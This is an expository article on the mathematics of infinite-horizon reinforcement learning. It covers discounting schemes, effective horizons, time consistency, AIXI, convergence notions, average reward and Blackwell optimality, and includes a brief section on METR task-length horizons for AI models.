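# Agents with infinite horizons and what can be proved about them in the limit

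## Agents, environments and value over endless time

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents learning by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. Some problems end, as a chess game does, but others have no fixed last step. A program that controls a building's heating runs until somebody switches it off, and its designers cannot say when that will be. Mathematicians usually model such cases as running forever and study how the agent performs in the long run.

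An infinite horizon simplifies the analysis considerably, since no step needs special treatment for being near the end. It also creates difficulties that finite problems do not have. Total reward may be infinite under both good and bad behaviour, and a theorem about the long run may give no information about the first million steps. Most of the vocabulary comes from general reinforcement learning, a theory that assumes as little as possible about the agent's environment and, in its basic form, puts no limit on the agent's computing power.

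### The interaction loop

At each step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are the movements of its motors and the data packets it sends over a network. Its observations are data from its cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far.

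A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or probabilities over actions, for every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward for every history and action. Together they determine the probability of each history, which is the product of the probabilities of each action and each observation-reward pair in it, given what came before. Expected reward is the average reward over histories, weighted by these probabilities.

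Most work in reinforcement learning assumes a much narrower kind of environment, the Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so the agent needs no memory to act well. Leike notes that most Atari 2600 games become MDPs once the last four screen images count as one observation. The console has 128 bytes of memory, so the number of states is huge but finite, at most 256^128.

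A general environment may depend on everything that has happened. For example, a door may open only for an agent that knocked three times on the first day. In a finite MDP, the agent can return to the same state, try different actions and compare the results. In a general environment, the agent's situation is its whole history, which grows at every step, so it never meets the same situation twice. With only two actions and two possible responses, there are already more than a million histories of length ten. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) points out that standard methods usually also assume the MDP is ergodic, which means that every state stays within reach whatever the agent has done. A general environment need not be ergodic and may contain a trap, a situation that the agent cannot leave and that permanently lowers the reward it can attain.

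Most theorems on endless time assume that agent and environment are separate and affect each other only through actions, observations and rewards. Leike calls this the dualistic model and finds it accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, but often false for an agent in the physical world, where the environment contains and runs the agent's own hardware. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also expresses the separation in probabilities. It writes the prior weight of an agent–environment pair as the product of a weight for the policy and a weight for the environment, so learning about one gives no information about the other.

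### From reward to value

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1. One policy earns 1 on every step, another earns 1/2 on every step, and a third earns nothing for a thousand years and 1 on every step after that. All three have infinite total reward, so total reward cannot rank them, even though the first is clearly the best.

The usual remedy is a discount function, which assigns a weight to the reward at each time step so that the weights have a finite sum. Geometric discounting, the most common kind, multiplies the weight at each step by a constant γ between 0 and 1, called the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and steps counted from zero, the first policy's discounted rewards add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The second policy's total is 5, and the third's is almost 0.

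*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the discounted sum with a utility function over whole histories, including endless ones. The function must be continuous, which here means that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. Continuity thus serves one purpose of the shrinking discount weights, which is to keep the remote future from mattering too much.

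Discounting makes it harder to compare an agent's prospects at different times, because the total weight on future rewards can shrink as time passes. The reward at step t has weight γₜ, and the rewards from step t onwards have total weight Γₜ. Under geometric discounting, Γₜ equals γᵗ/(1 − γ), which shrinks towards zero. With γ = 0.9, the total weight from step 100 onwards is about 0.00027. From then on, an agent that earns 1 on every step and an agent that earns 0 on every step differ by only 0.00027 in discounted reward, and by step 1,000 the difference is far smaller. The gap between any agent and an optimal one goes to zero in the same way, even if the agent does nothing, so a vanishing gap does not show that an agent has learned to act optimally.

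Normalised value removes the defect. It is the expected discounted future reward from a given history, divided by the discount weight that remains:

V = (1/Γₜ) × expected value of (γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …)

For geometric discounting the factor γᵗ cancels, and the formula becomes

V = (1 − γ) × expected value of (rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …)

The normalised value is a weighted average of future rewards. It always lies between 0 and 1, and an agent that earns 0.7 on every step has value 0.7 on step 1 and on step 1,000,000. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, stress that the division does not change which policy is best, because at any given time it divides every policy's value by the same number. The division serves only to keep values comparable in the limit. In the example with the two agents at step 100, the normalised gap is 1.

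The value of an action can be split into the next reward and the value of what follows. For geometric discounting, *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives this value as the expectation of (1 − γ) times the next reward plus γ times the value from the longer history that results. The next reward has a weight of one tenth when γ = 0.9 and one thousandth when γ = 0.999, so a patient agent loses very little from a single bad step, provided the step does no lasting damage.

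The optimal value from a history is the highest value that any policy can reach from that history onwards, so it depends on what has already happened. After an agent has wrecked its own motor, the optimal value may be 0.1, and if the agent achieves 0.1, its gap to the optimum is zero. Lattimore and Hutter state that an agent which has led itself into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal by this measure, since every policy does equally badly there.

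### Acting in an unknown environment

An agent that knows its environment can compute a best policy, but an agent that knows only a class of environments containing the true one has a harder problem. A Bayesian agent gives each environment in the class a prior weight, and the mixture environment is their weighted average. Suppose there are two environments, each with weight 1/2, and pressing a certain button yields a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 in one and 0.5 in the other. Under the mixture, a reward has probability 0.7. If the reward comes, the agent applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each weight by that environment's probability of a reward and dividing by 0.7. The weights become about 0.64 and 0.36, and the probability of a reward on the next press rises to about 0.76. The mixture's predictions thus depend on past events, even though neither environment has any memory. This is one reason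 the theory needs environments that depend on whole histories even when the world itself is simple.

A policy is Bayes-optimal if it maximises expected value in the mixture environment. It explores only as much as the prior makes worthwhile, which can be too little. Suppose a safe button always gives a reward of 0.8, while an untried button gives either 1 for ever or 0 for ever, and the agent's prior puts weight 1/4 on the good case. With γ = 0.9, staying with the safe button has value 0.8. Trying the other button has value 1 if it is good. If it is bad, the agent gets nothing for one step and then returns to the safe button, for a value of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The expected value of trying it is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.79, which is less than 0.8. So the Bayes-optimal agent never tries the button and never learns whether it is good. If it is good, the agent's value stays 0.2 below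 the optimum for ever. With γ = 0.99, the expected value of trying the button is about 0.84, so the agent tries it immediately.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the Bayes-optimal agent for the class of all computable environments. (Strictly, the class also includes environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below.) Hutter gave each environment the prior weight 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment that takes twenty more bits to describe than another starts with about a millionth of the other's weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations until the evidence counts against them. No computer can run AIXI. Kim and Lee treat it as a theoretical model of powerful goal-driven systems, and Leike also reads it as a description that leaves out the engineering, not as a plan for building anything.

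*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that AIXI counts as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent because its class of hypotheses is arguably the most general. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) more carefully claims that no other agent earns a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, although AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment. The prior depends on the programming language used to measure K, and Leike shows that some choices of language make AIXI behave very badly.

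### What it means for mistakes to die out

In a typical theorem about learning agents, the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value goes to zero. When the history is partly random, "goes to zero" can mean several things, and one schedule of mistakes is enough to distinguish them.

An agent that errs only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on makes ten mistakes in its first thousand steps and twenty in its first million, so the share of steps on which it errs falls from 1 per cent to 0.002 per cent. If a mistake scores 1 and a correct step scores 0, the agent's average error over time converges to zero. However, the agent never stops making mistakes, and each one is as bad as the first.

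The agent could instead make its one mistake in each stretch between consecutive powers of two at a step chosen uniformly at random. Between steps 1,024 and 2,047, for example, it would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of erring at any given step. The expected error at step t therefore goes to zero as t grows, even though the agent never stops making mistakes. This is called convergence in expectation, or "in mean".

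Convergence with probability 1 rules this out. It requires the error to go to zero on every history, except for a set of histories whose total probability is zero. The schedule meets this requirement if the agent errs at step 1 for certain, at step 2 with probability 1/2, at step 4 with probability 1/4, and so on. The expected number of mistakes over all time is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, so with probability 1 the agent eventually stops making mistakes.

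For errors that stay between 0 and 1, convergence with probability 1 implies both convergence in expectation and convergence in time average. Leike points out that neither of these two implies the other. Under the fixed schedule, the error converges in time average but not in expectation, because the expected error is 1 at every power of two. To get convergence in expectation but not in time average, let the agent err throughout the nth stretch with probability 1/n, independently of the other stretches. The expected error falls to zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so with probability 1 the agent errs throughout infinitely many stretches. At the end of each of these, it has spent more than half of its time so far in error, so its time-average error does not converge to zero.

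Leike applies the fixed schedule to values in a problem with two buttons, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0. If an agent presses the wrong button exactly at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, its total lost reward grows only logarithmically. But its normalised value at each of those steps is at least 1 − γ below the optimum, so the gap does not converge to zero. The average of the gap over time does go to zero, because each mistake lowers the value at its own step and at earlier steps, by smaller amounts the further back they are, and these reductions add up to at most 1 per mistake. The weaker of Lattimore and Hutter's two definitions of asymptotic optimality allows this pattern, since it permits infinitely many bad mistakes as long as the fraction of time they take up goes to zero.

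### Three meanings of "horizon"

The horizon in an "infinite-horizon problem" is the number of steps. A game with a limit of 200 moves has a finite horizon, and the heating program has an infinite one.

An agent's effective horizon is the smallest number of steps after which at most a share ε of the discount weight remains. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 per cent, it is 44 steps. Kim and Lee note that cutting off the calculation at the effective horizon changes the normalised value by at most ε. Rewards beyond the next 44 steps therefore have almost no effect on this agent's objective, even if it runs for ever.

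News about AI uses "horizon" in yet another sense, to mean the length of task that a system can complete. The figures come mostly from METR, a research group in Berkeley that tests AI models. As Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph*, METR records how long skilled people need for software tasks and fits a curve to a model's success rates on them. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half. It is measured in human working time and involves no discount factor. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for the second figure. The figure for Claude Mythos has since reached 16 hours, though Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that this is for software tasks at 50 per cent success.

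A model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. METR originally estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 per cent success and 27 minutes for 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real research tasks are far shorter than such benchmarks suggest.

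## Discount functions and how far ahead they look

How far ahead an agent looks, called its effective horizon, depends on its discount function and sometimes on its age, the number of the current step. Geometric discounting keeps the effective horizon constant, while other discount functions make it grow or shrink with age. Some discount functions also lead an agent to abandon its own plans even though it has learned nothing new.

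### Calculating the effective horizon

Leike requires only that a discount function's weights are never negative and have a finite sum. The weights may reach zero and stay there, as for an agent with a known end date. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter exclude that case by requiring that some weight always remains, because there is no long-run behaviour to analyse once an agent gives the future no weight.

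With Γₜ again as the total weight from step t onwards, the effective horizon at age t is the smallest k for which

Γₜ₊ₖ / Γₜ ≤ ε

Under geometric discounting this ratio is γᵏ, so the horizon k is log ε / log γ, rounded up, and does not depend on the age. With ε = 0.01, the horizon is 44 steps for γ = 0.9, 459 for γ = 0.99 and 4,603 for γ = 0.999. For γ near 1 it is roughly 4.6/(1 − γ), so adding another nine to the discount factor makes the horizon about ten times as long.

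The quadratic discount gives the reward at step t the weight 1/(t(t + 1)), which equals 1/t − 1/(t + 1). In the sum of these differences from step t onwards, neighbouring terms cancel, leaving 1/t. The ratio in the definition is therefore t/(t + k), which reaches 0.01 when k = 99t. This agent looks 99 steps ahead at its first step and 99,000 steps ahead at its thousandth. By step 47 its horizon is 4,653 steps, already longer than that of a geometric agent with γ = 0.999.

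The choice of ε strongly affects such comparisons. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) sets it to one half, which makes the quadratic agent's horizon equal to its age. Hutter remarks that people, too, seldom plan for more years than they have already lived. For γ = 0.9, the half-weight horizon is 7 steps. Lowering ε from one half to 1 per cent multiplies the geometric horizon by about six but the quadratic horizon by 99, because the quadratic weights decrease much more slowly.

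Hutter argues for a growing horizon on the grounds that every fixed horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess, and a designer who picks a discount factor γ has to guess the right time scale in advance. A growing horizon removes the need to guess but makes learning harder. Kim and Lee's agent predicts its discounted reward over the next H steps, so it must wait H steps to check each prediction. With γ = 0.999 and a permitted error of 1 per cent, H is 4,603. Under the quadratic discount no fixed H is long enough, and Lattimore and Hutter prove that under this discount no agent can achieve even weak asymptotic optimality in the class of all deterministic computable environments.

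### Weights that change with age

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) lets the agent use a new set of discount weights at every age. The table gives the weight that an agent of age t puts on the reward n steps ahead.

| Discounting | Weight on the reward n steps ahead | Effective horizon at ε = 0.01 | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime, ending at step m | 1 if t + n < m, otherwise 0 | 0.99 × (m − t), rounded up; shrinks with age | Yes |
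| Moving window of H steps | 1 if n < H, otherwise 0 | 0.99 × H, rounded up; constant | No |
| Geometric | γ^(t + n) | 44, 459 or 4,603 for γ = 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999; constant | Yes |
| Quadratic | 1/((t + n)(t + n + 1)) | 99t; grows with age | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κn) | None, because the weights have an infinite sum | No |

In the hyperbolic case, a larger κ makes the curve fall more steeply at the start. Economists often use this curve to describe human choices. Lattimore and Hutter make it summable by raising the denominator to a power β greater than 1. With κ = 1 and β = 2, the effective horizon is 61 steps at every age.

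An agent is time-consistent if, in every environment, the plan that is best by its weights at one age is still best by its weights at every later age. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this holds exactly when the weights at each age are a constant multiple of the original weights over the remaining steps. One direction is easy, because multiplying all the weights by the same number multiplies every policy's value by that number, so the ranking stays the same. For the other direction, suppose that the ratio between the weights of two dates changes as the agent ages. The agent must choose between a reward at one date and a reward at the other, with sizes that make it indifferent under its early weights. Under its later weights it will prefer one of the rewards, and the sizes can be adjusted slightly so that it prefers the other one early on and then switches.

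Fixed-lifetime, geometric and quadratic discounting are all consistent, because each date keeps its weight, up to a common factor, as the agent ages. The moving window and the hyperbolic curve are inconsistent. Their weights depend only on the delay, and the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that geometric discounting is the only consistent scheme of that kind. Two rewards that are one and two steps away today will be zero and one step away tomorrow. Consistency requires the same ratio of weights on both days, and repeating the argument for longer delays makes every ratio between neighbouring weights equal. Quadratic discounting can be consistent without being geometric because its weights depend on the date. An agent that restarted the quadratic curve at every step would be inconsistent, as would one whose designer raised γ from 0.9 to 0.99 halfway through its life.

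Inconsistency can leave an agent with no reward at all. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can stop at any step t and collect a single reward of t/(t + 1), so the offers are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. An agent with a moving window of two steps compares stopping now with stopping at the next step, finds the next offer better and waits. It does the same at every step, so it never collects anything. An agent that discounts geometrically with γ = 0.9 stops at step 3.

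Chess programs that search to a fixed depth also use a moving window. Lattimore and Hutter find that serious problems of this kind seem rare in practice, probably because few strategic games have such a reward structure. They also bound the possible loss by summing the differences between the discount weights at different ages. Rounding errors in a geometric discount are therefore harmless, as is cutting off a consistent discount function at a large enough depth.

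### Reversals, and an agent that foresees them

Many people would rather have 110 dollars in 31 days than 100 dollars in 30 days, yet choose 100 dollars today over 110 dollars tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting with κ = 0.2 per day reproduces both choices. From 30 days away, the 100 dollars are worth 100/7 = 14.3 and the 110 dollars are worth 110/7.2 = 15.3, so the agent plans to wait. On day 30, the 110 dollars are worth 110/1.2 = 91.7, so the agent takes the 100 dollars instead. Its preference switches when the smaller sum is five days away, where both options are worth 50. Under geometric discounting, the second option is always worth 1.1 × γ times the first, so the agent's choice doesn't change as the dates get closer.

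An agent that knows its weights will change can plan for the change. Lattimore and Hutter model this planning as a game with one player for each step. Each player chooses only the action at its own step, but judges the whole sequence of rewards by the weights the agent has at that step.

In one example, an agent can take a reward of 4 at step 1 and finish, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 at step 2 and finish, or take 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3. At step 1, its weights for the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, so finishing immediately is worth 8 and the longest route is worth 2 + 1 + 6 = 9. At step 2, however, its weights for steps 2 and 3 are 3 and 1, so it will prefer to take the 3 and finish, worth 9, than to take the longer route, worth 6. Continuing is therefore worth only 2 + 3 = 5 by the weights of step 1, and the agent does better to take the 4.

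A policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if no player can gain by changing its own action, whatever the history so far. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a policy exists if the weights are summable and the agent has finitely many actions and possible observations. They take a sequence of games in which rewards stop at later and later times, solve each game by working backwards from its end, and show that a subsequence of the solutions converges to an equilibrium of the infinite game.

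The equilibrium may not be unique. In the stopping problem with a two-step window, the agent stops at any odd step in one equilibrium and at any even step in another. The first yields 1/2 at step 1, and the second yields 2/3 at step 2. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, also found multiple equilibria in continuous time, for a government that weighs the welfare of successive generations and cannot bind its successors. Lattimore and Hutter regard this ambiguity as another reason to choose consistent discounting from the start.

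### Discounting as a chance of ending

Geometric discounting also describes an agent that values all rewards equally but may not live to collect them. Suppose that after each step the agent ends with probability 1 − γ, whatever it does, and receives nothing afterwards. The probability that it is still running n steps later is γⁿ, so the reward at that step adds γⁿ times its size to the expected total. The expected undiscounted total is therefore

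r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

which is the discounted sum. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, state the equality for every policy, state and action. Shwartz (2001), in *Death and Discounting*, likewise describes an MDP with discounted costs as equivalent to a process of finite, random duration.

An agent with γ = 0.99 behaves like one that lives for 100 steps on average and has just under a 1 per cent chance of outliving its effective horizon of 459 steps. This holds only if the agent's actions do not affect its risk of dying. If it can make itself safer, a constant discount factor no longer describes its situation.

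Often the agent does not know the risk. Suppose the chance of ending at each step is either 10 or 1 per cent, and the agent initially considers both equally likely. Survival is evidence for the lower risk. After 30 steps, the probability of the higher risk is about 5 per cent, and the expected chance of ending at the next step has fallen from 5.5 to 1.5 per cent. So the longer the agent lives, the less steeply it discounts the near future.

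Fedus and colleagues start from a result that Peter Sozou published in 1998. The discount factor is e^(−λ), where λ is the hazard rate, a measure of risk per unit of time. If the agent's prior over λ is exponential with mean κ, the probability of surviving n steps is exactly 1/(1 + κn), the hyperbolic curve. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) gives a formula for the expected hazard as the agent survives. With κ = 0.2, the expected hazard falls from 0.2 at the start to about 0.029 after 30 steps.

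This does not by itself make the agent inconsistent. Schultheis and colleagues weight a later reward by the probability of surviving until then, given that the agent has survived so far. At any given age, these weights are the original ones divided by a constant, so by Lattimore and Hutter's criterion the agent keeps to its plans. If it preferred the 110 dollars at the start, it still prefers them on day 30, because by then it has learned that the risk is probably low. Its preferences reverse when it restarts the discount curve at every step, as if it had no record of its own survival. Schultheis and colleagues make a related objection to the method of Fedus and colleagues, that its policy ignores elapsed time.

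Under the exponential prior, the agent is certain to end eventually, but its expected lifetime is infinite because the prior puts so much probability on hazards close to zero. Schultheis and colleagues show that for gamma priors, the value of bounded rewards is guaranteed to be finite only if the shape parameter exceeds 1, which excludes the exponential, a gamma distribution with shape parameter 1.

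A hyperbolic curve is also a weighted average of geometric curves, so Fedus and colleagues compute hyperbolic values by learning values for many discount factors at once. Shwartz warns against reading such a combination as a process with several time scales. It generally represents partial information, as when an agent does not know its hazard. Carmon and Shwartz, in *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting*, prove that for a class of discount functions they call exponentially representable, finite MDPs have optimal policies that stop depending on time after some step. In the example with two possible risks, an agent that survives long enough becomes almost certain of the 1 per cent risk and acts like a geometric agent with γ = 0.99.

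Fedus and colleagues tested their method in a small environment called Pathworld, where the agent chooses one of several paths and longer paths end in larger rewards. They drew a new hazard for each run from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. With the correct prior, the hyperbolic agent's estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 or more for agents with a single discount factor. An agent with γ = 0.975 also picked the best path, so the practical gain was smaller than the difference in error. When the true hazard came from a uniform distribution instead, the errors were almost the same, at 0.235 and 0.266.

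Their hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow, a strong existing program, on 14 of 19 Atari games. A version that learned the same range of values but acted on a single geometric discount did about equally well, so the improvement came from learning over many horizons rather than from choosing actions by hyperbolic discounting.

### The 2017 planning experiments

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (2017), Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues compared discount functions in an agent that already knew its environment, so learning could not affect the results. They extended the browser-based simulator from *AIXIjs* (2017). At each step, one action gave a reward of 4 and sent the agent back to the start. The other gave nothing five times in a row and 1,000 on the sixth. Over 200 steps, always choosing the small reward gave a total of 792, and always working towards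 the large one gave 33,000. The agent planned by Monte-Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of actions by sampling possible futures. The researchers counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from the plan the agent had made one step earlier.

Lamont and colleagues tried ten discount factors with geometric discounting and found no inconsistent actions at any of them. The agent was short-sighted up to γ = 0.4, far-sighted from 0.6, and wavered at 0.5. They attribute the wavering to a small difference in value between the two policies. Direct calculation does not support this, since at γ = 0.5 the far-sighted policy is worth 31.7 and the short-sighted one 8. The switch to the far-sighted policy should come near γ = 0.36, so the tree search probably made the agent more short-sighted than its discount function required.

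Among the hyperbolic agents, only the one with κ = 1.8 acted inconsistently, and it did so on all 200 steps. At each step it planned to take the small reward once more and then set out for the large one, but it never set out. The theory allows this kind of procrastination. The dependence on κ is harder to accept, because the agents were short-sighted for κ up to 1.8 and far-sighted above it, whereas under Lattimore and Hutter's formula agents with a smaller κ are more far-sighted. Under the formula that Lamont and colleagues print, the large reward was worth at least 62 and ten small rewards together were worth at most 12 throughout the tested range, so all of these agents should have set out for the large reward immediately.

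Power discounting, a close relative of the quadratic discount, gave the reward at step t the weight t^(−1.01). For about 100 steps the agent took only the small reward. It then began collecting the large reward, returning to the small one for a few steps at a time, and these returns grew shorter until it pursued only the large reward. It earned 15,412 in total. None of its actions were inconsistent, because a time-consistent agent may plan from the start to change its behavior later.

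Lamont and colleagues attribute the change to the agent's growing effective horizon, but that horizon was enormous from the start, at about 10²⁰⁰ times the agent's age by Leike's formula with ε = 0.01. Even at step 1, the large reward was worth about 164 and seven small ones about 10 in total, so an exact planner would have pursued the large reward immediately. The long short-sighted phase must therefore be partly due to the search or its implementation. Lamont and colleagues needed ten times as many samples for this agent as for the others, because its weights became so small with age that the search could no longer distinguish good actions from bad ones.

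## Average reward and the limit of perfect patience

An agent with any discount factor γ below 1 favours earlier rewards. To remove this bias, a designer can drop the discount weights and rank policies by their average reward, or look for the policy that is best as γ approaches 1. The two approaches are closely related in finite MDPs, but they can disagree in larger environments, where sometimes no algorithm can compute the answer.

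### Three reward streams

Suppose an agent can choose a windfall that pays 5 at once and nothing afterwards, a salary that pays nothing at the first step and 1 at every later step, or neither.

| Stream | Total after n steps | Discounted sum | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall: 5, 0, 0, 0, … | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Salary: 0, 1, 1, 1, … | n − 1 | γ/(1 − γ) | 1 |
| Nothing: 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 | 0 | 0 |

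A discounting agent prefers the salary to the windfall only if γ/(1 − γ) > 5, which means γ > 5/6. The salary is worth 4 when γ = 0.8 and 9 when γ = 0.9.

The average reward of a policy is the limit, where it exists, of its expected mean reward per step as the number of steps grows. By this measure the salary is best, and no discount factor is needed. But the windfall and nothing both have an average of 0, although anyone would prefer the windfall. More generally, as Hutter notes, the rewards in any finite initial period have no effect on the average, so an agent could waste its first million years without lowering its score.

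The average can also jump when a policy changes only slightly, as Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. Suppose an agent gets no reward until it moves to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step for ever, and its policy is to move there with probability p at each step. The average reward is 1 for every positive p, but 0 if p is 0. The normalised discounted value has no such jump. With γ = 0.99, it is 0 at p = 0 and about 0.09 at p = 0.001.

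The overtaking criterion compares running totals instead. One stream overtakes another if its total is higher from some step onwards. The salary overtakes the windfall at step 7, when the totals are 6 and 5, and the windfall is ahead of nothing from the start. However, some streams swap the lead for ever. Consider a loop of four states that pay 1, 0, 0 and 1, and an agent that can enter the loop at its first state or its third. The two choices yield

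1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, …
0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, …

The difference between their running totals is 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 and so on, so neither overtakes the other.

David Blackwell proposed a criterion in 1962 that settles all of these cases. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor below 1 from some threshold upward. Among the three streams in the table, the salary is Blackwell-optimal, with a threshold of 5/6. If the salary is unavailable, the windfall is Blackwell-optimal, because it is better than receiving nothing at every discount factor. In the loop, entering at the first state gives a discounted sum that is higher by (1 − γ)/(1 + γ²). This is positive for every γ below 1, so entering there is Blackwell-optimal, although the advantage is only about 0.005 at γ = 0.99.

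For some reward streams, the average never settles to a limit. Hutter gives the example of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The mean reward is exactly 1/3 after 3, 15 and 63 steps, but 0.71, 0.68 and 0.67 after 7, 31 and 127 steps, and it keeps swinging between 1/3 and roughly 2/3 forever. A theorist can still rank such streams by the lower or upper end of the swing, but the two rankings may differ.

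### Why every finite MDP has a Blackwell-optimal policy

In a finite MDP with a fixed discount factor, at least one stationary deterministic policy is optimal from every state. Such a policy always takes the same action in the same state, so with ten states and three actions there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of them. The search for a Blackwell-optimal policy can therefore start from a finite list.

Grand-Clément and Petrik set out the rest of the proof. The values of a stationary policy satisfy

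v = r + γPv

where v lists the values of the states, r lists the expected rewards and P contains the transition probabilities under the policy. These are ordinary linear equations. Cramer's rule gives each value as a ratio of two determinants, and both determinants are polynomials in γ. The difference between the values of two policies is then also a ratio of polynomials, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many discount factors.

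There are only finitely many discount factors at which any two policies swap places in any state, so the largest of these is below 1. Above it, the ranking never changes, and a policy that is optimal at one discount factor is optimal at all the others in that range. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) also concludes that the range of discount factors from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal stationary policy.

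The same policy can be optimal on several separate intervals of discount factors. Grand-Clément and Petrik construct MDPs with just two policies in which the optimal policy switches from one to the other as many times as one likes as γ increases. Finding the same optimal policy at γ = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 therefore does not prove that it is Blackwell-optimal.

### Gain and bias

For γ close to 1, the discounted sum of a stationary policy has the form

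g/(1 − γ) + b + terms that go to zero as γ approaches 1

The gain g is the average reward. The bias b is the total amount by which the rewards exceed the gain over all time, or the long-run mean of that total if it keeps oscillating. The windfall has gain 0 and bias 5. The salary's discounted sum is γ/(1 − γ) = 1/(1 − γ) − 1, so its gain is 1 and its bias is −1. The bias is negative because the first reward is 1 below the average. At γ = 0.999, the gain adds 1,000 to the salary's value and the bias subtracts 1.

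When two policies have different gains, the one with the higher gain has the higher discounted value for every γ close enough to 1. If their gains are equal, the one with the higher bias does, as in the choice between the windfall and nothing. In the four-state loop, both ways of entering have gain 1/2 and bias 0, so their ranking depends on the next term, which is proportional to 1 − γ.

A Blackwell-optimal policy is best in this term-by-term comparison, no matter how many terms are compared. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, note that the first n terms always suffice in an MDP with n states. They show that a number of terms proportional to √n is enough if all transitions are deterministic and the rewards are integers of limited size.

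### How close to 1 is close enough

A designer who knew the threshold could find a Blackwell-optimal policy simply by choosing any discount factor above it and solving the discounted problem. But the threshold needs a careful definition, as Grand-Clément and Petrik show with an agent that chooses once among three short reward streams.

| Rewards | Discounted sum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0, 6, −8 | 6γ − 8γ² |
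| 0, 8/3, −16/9 | (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ² |

Taking the 1 is optimal up to γ = 1/4. The stream with the 6 is better between γ = 1/4 and γ = 1/2, and taking the 1 is optimal again from γ = 1/2 onwards. But at exactly γ = 3/4 the stream with the 8/3 is also worth 1, so a planner using that discount factor might choose it, even though it is worse at every nearby one. Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore define the Blackwell discount factor as the point beyond which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal, which makes it 3/4 here rather than 1/2.

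They also give an upper bound on this number that holds for every finite MDP with rational rewards and probabilities. The threshold and 1 are both roots of the same polynomial with integer coefficients. Number theory gives a minimum distance between two different roots of such a polynomial, so the threshold must be at least that far below 1. For ten states, with probabilities in tenths and rewards in tenths between −1 and 1, their formula gives a distance of about 10⁻⁵⁵³.

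Allamigeon and colleagues improve the bound by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, which gives polynomials of about half the degree with much smaller coefficients. For the same ten-state MDPs, their formula puts the threshold at least 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ below 1. This is a large improvement, but an agent with a discount factor this close to 1 still has an effective horizon of about 85 trillion steps at ε = 0.01, or 2.7 million years at one step per second.

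Some MDPs do need such patience. In an example by Allamigeon and colleagues, adapted here for an agent that maximises reward, the agent can do nothing or buy a ticket for 1 unit of reward. If it then succeeds nine times in a row, with probability 1/10 each time, it reaches a state that gives a reward of 1 per step for ever. After any failure it returns to the start. Buying tickets is optimal only if the eventual income, worth about 1/(1 − γ), is large enough to offset the one-in-a-billion chance of winning, so the threshold is about 1 − 10⁻⁹. An agent with γ = 0.999999 would never buy a ticket, even though buying tickets until one wins gives the best average reward.

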